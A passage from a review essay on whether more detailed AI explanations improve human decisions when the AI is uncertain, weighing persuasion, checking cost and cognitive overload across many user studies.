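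The paper's results on "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also count against the abstract's conclusion that the explanations are persuasive but not informative. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and was 43.9% in the group that read arguments for the answer. A fairer reading is that people who saw explanations accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and that the additional answers were more often right than wrong.

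The participants' ratings are stronger evidence for the persuasion view. When people found the raw reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. Designers who choose explanations by users' helpfulness ratings could therefore end up choosing the most persuasive ones.

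### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Whether the astronaut takes another measurement depends on how sure she feels, and longer explanations can make people surer without making them better at judging whether an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

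Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers couldn't recover from the explanations.

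In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of three lengths. For the older model GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People became more confident with each increase in length. But they scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest versions, and the statistical test moderately favored no real difference.

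These low scores partly reflect the design. Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model sounded sure or unsure, independently of whether it was right, so anyone who relied on its wording was following a cue unrelated to accuracy. This design can't explain the effect of length on confidence, because all three lengths had the same mix of sure and unsure wording.

People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". In a detailed explanation of uncertain advice, the admission of doubt may therefore lower people's confidence, while the length of the text may raise it.

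Steyvers and colleagues then examined only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. But their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to improve on the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they rejected.

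In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image.

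People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. This rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the change in accuracy after the explanation was not. But confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, and people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds, which would hide some of an explanation's benefit.

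Other experiments have found that people are too confident in bad decisions. In a fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but the decision-makers were language models, so the result isn't evidence about people.

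*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations appeared to increase reliance on the AI's predictions without meaningfully improving average accuracy or the calibration of people's confidence. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none. Persuasive explanations also lengthened response times, which suggests that people read them instead of just accepting the answer at a glance.

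### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, work out the answer herself, or use the explanation to check the AI. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, she has little reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit in many earlier experiments to explanations of this kind.

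Researchers tested the argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake.

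The highlighted route reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes, where solving the maze unaided took much more effort than following a line. It did not reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route, but people had to trace it onto the maze step by step, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation.

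Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the AI's errors as obvious as possible by turning the route blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. People therefore don't always defer to an AI that explains itself, and they check more when checking is easy or more money is at stake.

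The maze experiment was unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, only three of the 12 wrong answers had an explanation that contradicted itself. A reader could have followed every step of the other nine explanations without noticing a mistake, unless she already knew the facts or looked them up. The two experiments are compatible, because explanations reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to spot but can increase it when they give a plausible argument that the reader can't check.

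The same distinction may explain why Cohen and colleagues found opposite patterns in two tasks. In another experiment, they compared forms of advice from AIs that were right on six out of ten visual puzzles. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written explanations, and 37.5% when they saw probabilities for each option. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

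Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people LSAT logic questions, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Explanations written by a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%, which was better than the AI would have done by itself. People accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5%. Persuasion alone can't explain this result, because it would have made people correct fewer errors.

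An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to match the words to shapes in a picture, much as she would with written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking, so this account of their results is only plausible. The content of the explanations also mattered. When Cohen and colleagues reused the short expert arguments that had not helped people in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants were right only 55.5% of the time.

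### What the cost of checking implies for uncertain advice

A simple formula shows what this account predicts when the AI is unsure. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, L the loss from following wrong advice, q the probability that a check reveals an error if there is one, and c the cost of the check. If finding the error avoids the whole loss, checking is worthwhile when

q·(1 − p)·L > c.

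For the astronaut, L is the 20-minute repair, c is the two minutes spent measuring the airflow, and q is 1, so measuring is worthwhile at 52% but not at 95%. People who sensibly weigh the pros and cons of checking should therefore check more when the AI is uncertain, provided they know it is uncertain and have a check that works.

Suppose instead that the explanation is a two-minute argument for replacing the filter, and that reading it would expose only one error in ten. Even in the near tie, the expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.48 × 20 = 0.96 minutes, less than the two minutes spent reading. By this reasoning, more detail is worth reading only if it makes errors easier to find, including when the AI is uncertain.

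The formula also shows how persuasion can prevent checking. The astronaut acts on her own estimate of p, which may differ from the assistant's. If the assistant's argument convinces her that the filter is 90% likely to be at fault, her expected benefit from measuring the airflow falls to 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. That is no more than the measurement takes, so she has no reason to do it. Placing "52%" prominently before the argument might keep her estimate closer to the truth, and naming the airflow measurement would save her from having to think of a check.

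Presenting the case against the AI's answer could also make errors easier to find, because readers no longer have to think of the objections themselves. Palod and colleagues tested this with explanations that gave arguments for and against each answer. People accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% with no explanation. Summaries of the model's reasoning also improved both rates, but by less (66.0% and 51.0%). No other format improved both by more than a fraction of a point. With only 25 people in each group, these improvements could be due to chance.

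The maze studies didn't test whether deep explanations are more useful when the AI is uncertain. Larger mazes were harder for people, but the AI was right on 80% of both large and small ones. When an AI is uncertain, its advice is more likely to be wrong, but the task may be no harder for the person. For example, one measurement could be enough to decide between two almost equally likely causes of a spacecraft fault, while an astronaut could find it very difficult to verify a diagnosis the AI gives with 95% confidence.

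If Advanced explanations worked by persuasion in the spacecraft experiment by Dutta and colleagues, participants should have accepted more of Daphne's diagnoses, both correct and wrong. If the explanations made errors easier to find, as the cost-benefit account holds, participants should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, especially when the explanation identified a reading that could distinguish between the two leading causes. We can't tell which happened from overall performance and reliance, because both can rise when people agree more often with an assistant that is usually right.

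## The case that added detail overloads the decision-maker

An explanation can be accurate and easy to check and still fail because the reader can't take it all in. An overloaded astronaut may lose track halfway, never reach the sentence about measuring the airflow, and replace the filter because it came first. She might also replace it because she read the case for the filter and was persuaded, but then she would need a reason to doubt the AI rather than less to read. Overload should also slow people down, raise their mental workload or make them miss things, which persuasion needn't do.

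### Working memory and hard cases

People hold the information they are reasoning about in working memory, a small temporary store. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) cites psychological research that puts its limit at about four items. Cognitive load theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist John Sweller in 1988, starts from this limit. It distinguishes intrinsic load, the effort the task itself requires, from extraneous load, the effort its presentation adds. Intrinsic load grows with the number of things a person has to consider together, while extraneous load grows when, for example, she has to search three paragraphs for two numbers she wants to compare. If the two loads together exceed her capacity, she loses track of some of the information.

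When the assistant is 95% sure of a full filter, the astronaut has little to keep in mind beyond one fault and its repair. When it is split 52% to 48% between the filter and the fan, she has to weigh two faults and a sign of each, the slow rise in carbon dioxide that points to the filter and the low current that points to the fan. That makes four items before she considers how long each repair takes or how long the air will last. Padding that she could safely skim in the clear case may now make her forget something she needs. On this view, long explanations should do the most harm when the AI is uncertain, even though their advocates expect them to be most useful then.

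However, more text doesn't always mean more load. If an explanation sets out the evidence for both faults side by side, the astronaut doesn't have to remember it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations significantly lowered people's ratings of mental demand and effort in a task involving Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Their overall workload scores did not change significantly.

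Experimental results are also mixed on whether explanations fail on hard decisions. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, a 2024 study cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), found that explanations based on the features behind the AI's advice reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes. This may be because anyone can follow a highlighted route without already knowing the way out, but judging a list of influential features requires some idea of which features ought to matter. Written explanations also raised accuracy by 24 points on the demanding LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used. Hard decisions therefore leave people less capacity for an explanation that adds work, but they also increase the benefit of one that saves work.

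### Early experiments on the size of explanations

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites research on information overload going back to 1982, which found that people's judgments get worse when they have to evaluate too many alternatives or attributes.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza and colleagues (2013) tested explanations of a music recommender with 17 people. They distinguished soundness (how truthfully an explanation describes the system) from completeness (how much of the system it describes). More complete explanations helped participants understand the recommender, and participants found them more worth the effort. Heavily simplified explanations, which were low in soundness, increased mental demand and reduced trust. Simplifying an explanation can therefore add to the reader's work, presumably because she has to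 puzzle over what doesn't fit.

Narayanan and colleagues (2018) varied the size of explanations more directly. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), their study of 100 people found that larger explanations, repeated variables and additional concepts made people slower and less satisfied. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which more complex explanations slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The delay matters for an astronaut breathing bad air, but these results don't show that complexity makes people choose wrongly.

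*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its inputs and its prediction. The model made large mistakes on a few unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting those mistakes.

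The researchers suggested information overload as the reason. Greater trust is a less likely explanation, because people did not generally follow the transparent model's predictions more closely than the opaque model's. When a later experiment added a sentence pointing out the unusual features, people using the transparent model no longer did worse than those using the opaque one. The display of weights therefore seems to have distracted people from the features they most needed to notice.

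### The inverted-U hypothesis

If too little information leaves people guessing and too much overwhelms them, performance should rise and then fall as detail increases, forming an inverted U. Reading time alone can explain part of this shape. Suppose that in a near tie, the first sentence of an explanation saves the astronaut 8 minutes on average, and each further sentence saves half as much as the one before (4 minutes, 2 minutes, 1 minute). If each sentence takes her 1.5 minutes to read and think through, she gains time from the first three and loses time on the rest. In a clear case, where the first sentence saves only 2 minutes, she should stop after one.

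Uncertainty makes each sentence more valuable here, which favors a longer explanation. But it also leaves her less spare capacity. If each sentence takes 3 minutes to absorb in the near tie, the best length falls from three sentences to two. Uncertain cases therefore call for longer explanations only if uncertainty increases the value of detail by more than it increases the effort of absorbing it, and only experiments can show whether it does.

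To show an inverted U, an experiment must test at least three levels of detail on the same cases, and people must do significantly better with the middle level than with either extreme. Researchers need more levels to locate the peak. To connect the curve to AI uncertainty, they also have to test every level both on cases where the AI is certain and on cases where it is uncertain.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that a language model had given to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could see that the two didn't match.

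| AI's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly. For wrong answers, that chance peaks at medium length, as predicted, but the evidence is weak. Each question had an answer of only one length, and the researchers sorted the answers into thirds by length afterwards. With only seven wrong answers, each group averaged fewer than three, so one unusually obvious error among the medium answers could have produced the peak. The estimates are also imprecise, with ranges of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. Even the longest answer was only 150 words, less than a minute's reading, so overload is not the obvious reason for people's poor performance.

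Other experiments with three levels of detail don't show this peak. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment on unmanned vehicles, performance rose with each increase in transparency. Steyvers and colleagues found moderate evidence that people were no worse at telling right answers from wrong with the longest explanations than with the shortest. Both results could fit an inverted U if the levels tested covered only part of the curve, so the hypothesis is hard to refute unless someone predicts where the peak will be.

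Margondai and Mouloua try to predict it with a theory of "autonomy depletion". They propose that explanations make people question their own judgment, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control until they disengage. In their model, the sense of control grows or shrinks at an average rate of

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²,

where I is the amount of information, μ₀ is the rate at which control recovers without it, and β and γ set how quickly information drains it. Above a certain amount of information the rate becomes negative. People with more working memory can lose more control before they disengage. The model implies that an AI should explain more while its user is fresh and less when she is tired.

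Margondai and Mouloua tested the theory only in computer simulations, which can't provide evidence for an inverted U because one is built into the model. Its formula for decision quality multiplies the amount of information by a factor that shrinks rapidly as information increases, so quality must rise and then fall regardless of how real people behave.

The experiments that Margondai and Mouloua cite don't establish the curve either. They credit it to a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues. But as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, that paper compared a simple explanation with three designs that force people to think, such as making them choose an answer before they see the AI's. It didn't compare increasing amounts of detail. Margondai and Mouloua also cite a 2021 study by Wanner and colleagues in which, by their account, physicians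 achieved 55% performance with "global" explanations, which describe how a model works in general, and 81% to 87% with "local" ones, which give the reasons for a single answer. The local explanations may have helped more because they were about the case at hand, not because they were shorter.

### Information load in the diabetes experiment

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried to put a number on how much information different kinds of support contain. They asked 108 people which of two meals would better control the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose by themselves, then again after seeing the AI's choice, and then once more with extra support. Each group of 18 people received one of six kinds:

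- written reasons
- pictures with the foods labelled
- confidence scores for the AI and the participant
- a request to estimate both confidence scores themselves
- questions to think about
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past performance

The researchers calculated an "explanation information load" for each kind of support from the length of its text or the number of elements it contained. This load describes the display and does not measure anyone's mental effort. Participants also answered questions about mental demand and the AI's consistency, and their combined scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.26).

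The calculated load also fails to predict which aids improved accuracy. Confidence scores and the performance chart had the same load, 0.602, but accuracy rose significantly with the scores (p = 0.004) and not with the chart (p = 0.092). The reflective questions had the highest load, 1.965, and no significant benefit, which Chen, Luo and Sra say was probably due to overload. But asking people for their own confidence estimates had no significant benefit either, even though its load was lower than that of the written reasons. The paper contradicts itself about whether the written reasons or the labelled pictures improved accuracy, so its results don't give a reliable curve relating load to accuracy.

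Even the benefit of the confidence scores may have another cause. A language model estimated how likely each participant was to choose the right meal, and the researchers gave it both her earlier choices and the correct answer to the current question. She could therefore have taken a low score as a hint to switch.

### Uncertainty by answer, reasoning step or word

An AI can also give more detail about the uncertainty itself. A single score for a long answer may hide that the model has high confidence in its general claims but low confidence in one crucial detail. In principle, marking the doubtful part shows people what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions using answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

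One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with a score. A fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
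| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the shaded words significantly increased agreement with the AI, and the increase was similar for correct and incorrect answers. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement added about as many errors as correct decisions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked on fewer links and made fewer web searches than those with no uncertainty information. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people checked, but all of them show less checking in the diagram group. These participants checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 against 4.25 on a five-point scale). One explained that the AI tool had already summarised all the key information. For the astronaut, the equivalent would be to study a careful diagram of the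 evidence for each fault and then not measure the airflow.

This evidence fits the overload view only partly. People faced with dozens of shaded words may have given up on interpreting them and accepted the answer. But no group took significantly longer than the others, and the experiment did not measure workload. The shading might instead have reassured people, because when an answer contains one wrong fact, most of it still looks safe.

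The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The researchers calculated each word's score from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it, but they asked the model to state its confidence in the whole answer and in each argument. These are different quantities, since a model can assign similar probabilities to two synonyms while stating high confidence in the fact they express. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method and form of display. Using different ones makes the comparison realistic, but we can't tell from the results whether the level of detail, the method or the form of display caused the differences.

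Professionals can have trouble with simpler displays. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* tested staffing forecasts with people experienced in planning shifts. Each forecast came with a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted these ranges, which also made them less confident in their decisions. Numerical detail is no more useful than a word like "likely" if the reader misinterprets it.

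### Showing the AI's intermediate steps

Language models can break a problem into steps and show their answer to each. This should help people find the step that went wrong, but it also gives them more to work through. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off with 233 people who checked ten factual claims. The AI divided each claim into smaller facts, looked for evidence on each one and combined the results. Its final verdict was right for seven of the ten claims.

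A control group made its decision in one step. A second group also saw the AI's steps and its answer to each. The remaining groups worked through the steps themselves, and one of these also had to rate how useful each supporting document was. The table averages the results that He and colleagues give for each claim.

| Workflow | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
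|---|---|---|---|
| One-step decision | 86.5% | 34.0% | 70.7% |
| Saw the AI's steps | 85.7% | 24.4% | 67.3% |
| Worked through the steps | 79.7% | 34.4% | 66.1% |
| Worked through the steps and rated documents | 74.4% | 32.2% | 61.8% |

The control group did best overall. People who only saw the steps were worse at rejecting wrong advice, as the persuasion view would predict. Those who worked through the steps rejected more correct advice without catching more errors on average. He and colleagues emphasise that working through the steps can help when the AI is misleading. It raised accuracy from 9.3% to 25.8% on one of the three misleading claims, but lowered it from 33.3% to 14.5% on another.

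Only the people who rated documents reported significantly higher mental demand than the other groups. Overload may explain why they did worst, though their effort came from an extra task as well as extra information. Overload doesn't readily explain why the other two groups did worse than the control group, since their workload was not measurably higher.

Users complain about long reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in a model's reasoning described it as too long, repetitive and badly organised. Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) wanted to see the model's reasoning but struggled to engage with it when it appeared as one long text. The quality of the reasoning also affects how easy it is to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found verifiably correct reasoning easier to follow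 than a model's raw reasoning, summaries of it, or explanations written afterwards. This matters for uncertain advice because a model that has trouble with a problem may also produce reasoning that is harder to read.

### Whether people read explanations

A long explanation can overload people only if they try to read it, and Spillner and colleagues discovered by accident that people often don't. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, which the researchers included to identify inattentive participants. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

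Most of these people were not simply careless, since participants raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, close to the AI's own 73%. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

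When the AI disagreed with people, written explanations took longer to consider than highlighting or charts, and made the odds of switching to its answer about 6.5 times as high as with no explanation. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. So the explanations had the most influence on people who could hardly use them to tell good advice from bad.

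People skip most of the detail they don't need, which protects them from overload but also makes detail an unreliable safeguard. They are least likely to read a warning when they and the AI favour the same wrong answer. For example, if the astronaut already suspects the filter and the assistant lists it first, she may never read that the fan is drawing too little current.

It also makes workload scores hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), showing people several answers from a language model instead of one did not significantly increase their workload scores. The researchers point out that engaging with all the answers would take more work, so participants may not have engaged with them all. An unchanged score can mean that the detail was easy to absorb or that people ignored it. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues is more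 informative because performance also rose, which suggests that people used the additional information.

### A summary first and detail on request

The usual reply to the overload argument is that designers can show a short summary and let people open the details, an approach called progressive or layered disclosure. The astronaut might first see "Filter 52%, fan 48%. Measure airflow at the outlet", then tap to see the readings behind those figures.

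Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, based their version of this argument on two studies of how people react to transparent systems. In one study, participants expected a system to perform better if it gave continuous feedback on its workings, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the feedback was distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about the system. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, including feedback that hides potential errors. This approach might help someone learn to use an unfamiliar system, but it is poorly suited to an uncertain diagnosis, because the reader most needs to know that the diagnosis could be wrong.

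Several recent designs present information in layers but have not yet been shown to improve decisions. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a planned system with a plain-language summary that users can expand. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose principles for managing the flow of information and illustrate them with mock-ups. In *Visible Reasoning* (2026), 46 of 50 participants rated a list of evidence as helpful when the most influential items came first. This is encouraging evidence for that order, but Palod and colleagues found that people's ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to whether they judge the AI's answers correctly.

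In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) asked 44 people to use a simulated smartwatch assistant that recommended everyday actions, such as opening an app. Each participant tried it with no explanation, with ordinary written explanations, with a structured display of the activity, object, location and goal behind the recommendation, and with an adaptive version of that display. The adaptive version showed the explanation automatically when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise only on request.

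The structured display let people act faster and reduced their cognitive load while reading, but they were less satisfied with it than with full text because it left out details they wanted. Trust and satisfaction were lower with the adaptive version than when the structured display was always shown. Participants liked having control over the adaptive version, but opening explanations took extra effort. They accepted more recommendations when the structured display was always on, but that is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Wang and colleagues therefore show that a compact format can save effort, but not that adapting it to uncertainty improves decisions. Bansal and colleagues, who did measure accuracy, found no overall gain from varying the reasons according to the AI's confidence.

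Another way to shorten an explanation is to remove the parts readers would consider irrelevant. *Selective Explanations* (2023) used people's input to choose which parts to show. These shorter explanations improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with full ones when cases were randomly sampled, but accuracy and reliance did not change significantly with a fixed set of cases. Participants who had to provide the input themselves also had a higher cognitive load, which partly defeated the purpose of the selection.

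Layered explanations also depend on the AI's confidence being accurate. Suppose a system hides its explanation whenever it is at least 90% confident, and 100 cases pass this threshold with an average confidence of 95%. If the system is well calibrated, about five of the hidden explanations support wrong answers, but if it is overconfident and right only 80% of the time, 20 do. Few people may open those explanations, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source.

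## Does the benefit of detail grow as uncertainty rises?

If detailed explanations help people choose between close options, their benefit should grow as the AI becomes less certain. If they only persuade, the benefit should nearly disappear, and if they overload the reader, it should shrink or turn into harm. In the 2026 Daphne experiment, the benefit seems to have grown.

Several other experiments varied both the explanation and the uncertainty. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers varied uncertainty in different ways. Some made the AI wrong more often, some made outcomes less predictable, and some picked cases in which the AI had little confidence in its answer.

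### An AI that makes more mistakes

In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) varied the AI's reliability. They gave 54 people seven facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the AI's prediction before each decision and learned afterwards whether they and the AI had been right. Everyone made 20 decisions with the AI at 60% reliability, 20 at 75% and 20 at 90%.

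One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw charts for the two facts that most influenced the prediction. For example, a chart might show the share of people at each education level who earned over $50,000. A third group saw the charts and the AI's confidence score.

The explanations made a difference only when the AI was 60% reliable. At that level, both groups with charts accepted more of the AI's correct predictions than the group that saw only the prediction, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong ones. The third group did no better than the second (p = 0.92 for accepting correct predictions) and took longer to decide than the prediction-only group.

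At 60% reliability, 12 of the 20 predictions are correct, and each additional correct prediction a person accepts adds 5 percentage points to their accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people distrust even the correct answers of an unreliable AI, and that explanations help them recognise some of these. This supports the claim that explanations are most useful when the AI performs badly. But the astronaut also needs to notice when the assistant is wrong, and the charts didn't help with that.

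The experiment is also weak evidence that the charts raised acceptance more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Acceptance rose significantly for correct predictions and not for wrong ones, but that doesn't show that the two changes differed. At 60% reliability each person saw only eight wrong predictions, so the researchers measured acceptance of wrong advice less precisely. They describe the overall rise in acceptance as a persuasive effect.

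The statistics also have a problem. For the interaction between explanation and reliability, the paper reports 153 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation. Measuring 54 people at three levels of reliability produces 162 scores, and subtracting one for each of the nine group averages leaves 153. That figure would be right if each score came from a different person. An analysis that accounted for repeated measurements of the same people would have had about 100.

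This apparent mistake did not necessarily exaggerate the interaction. An analysis that ignores which person produced each score treats lasting differences between people as random noise, which usually makes changes within a person harder to detect. Still, the published p-values are unreliable, and the key comparisons are between groups of only about 18 people.

Low reliability is also different from uncertainty about a particular case. Only the third group could see how confident the AI was in each prediction, and those scores may have been misleading. The researchers selected the cases to reach each level of reliability, so a score of 80% didn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

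### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, varied aleatoric uncertainty. Each of their 609 participants ran an imaginary bread store and decided every day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Daily demand could be anywhere from 450 to 550 loaves in the low-variability version and from 50 to 950 in the high-variability version. The researchers didn't tell participants these ranges.

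In each of 30 rounds, participants with AI entered an order, saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two. A control group of 93 people worked without AI. The AI adjusted its recommendations to past sales, and by the last five rounds they were within about 3% of the best possible order. Some participants with AI learned nothing specific about the model. Others read about the reasoning behind its recommendations, the steps it uses to calculate them, or both. The table shows how often each group adopted the AI's order.

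| What participants learned about the model | Low variability | High variability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it recommends what it does | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates an order | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The most comprehensive explanation lowered adoption by 12.3 points under high variability and by 6.6 points under low variability. In this comparison, detail seems to do more harm when conditions are less predictable. But the explanation that covered only the calculation showed the opposite pattern, lowering adoption by 4.0 points under high variability and by 10.2 points under low variability.

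None of the interactions was statistically significant. After adjusting for people's initial trust in AI, Altintas and colleagues estimated that the comprehensive explanation lowered adoption by 6.2 points more under high variability than under low. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be large or could be in the opposite direction.

Even if explanations reduced adoption equally at both levels of variability, they would reduce profit much more under high variability. Participants could have earned 27% more by always following the AI under high variability, but only 3% more under low variability. If all rejected recommendations within a level cost about the same, the 12.3-point fall in adoption under high variability would have cost roughly 6% of profit, and the 6.6-point fall under low variability about 0.3%.

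The persuasion view doesn't predict that detail will make people reject good advice. Altintas and colleagues attribute this rejection to "computational overconfidence". Someone who understands how the model calculates an order can imitate the calculation and may believe she can do it better. She would usually be wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the model.

The evidence for this account comes from participants' comments, so it is plausible but untested. Altintas and colleagues also cite a field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues at a retail company, where staff more often followed a model they couldn't interpret than the simpler one it replaced.

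Random demand can also make good advice look bad. If the best order is 600 loaves but customers buy only 200, the manager throws away 400 loaves even though the order was right. Participants followed the AI more often when demand variability was high than when it was low (48.3% vs. 37.5%), but trusted it less afterwards (3.8 vs. 4.8 on a seven-point scale).

Their willingness to follow the AI's advice also faded. The researchers' estimates imply that adoption was about 27 points higher under high variability than under low when the advice began, but that this gap had closed by the end. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the AI by how closely each order matched that day's demand, although its aim was to maximise profit over many days. Another group, which saw the AI's accumulated profit beside its own, reported more trust at both levels of variability, but the researchers recruited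 that group four months after the others.

The experiment is a poor test of the astronaut's situation because the explanations covered how the model works in general, not whether a particular day's recommendation was doubtful or what further evidence would help. The AI's advice was also good at both levels of variability, so participants had few errors to catch.

### Low confidence in a particular case

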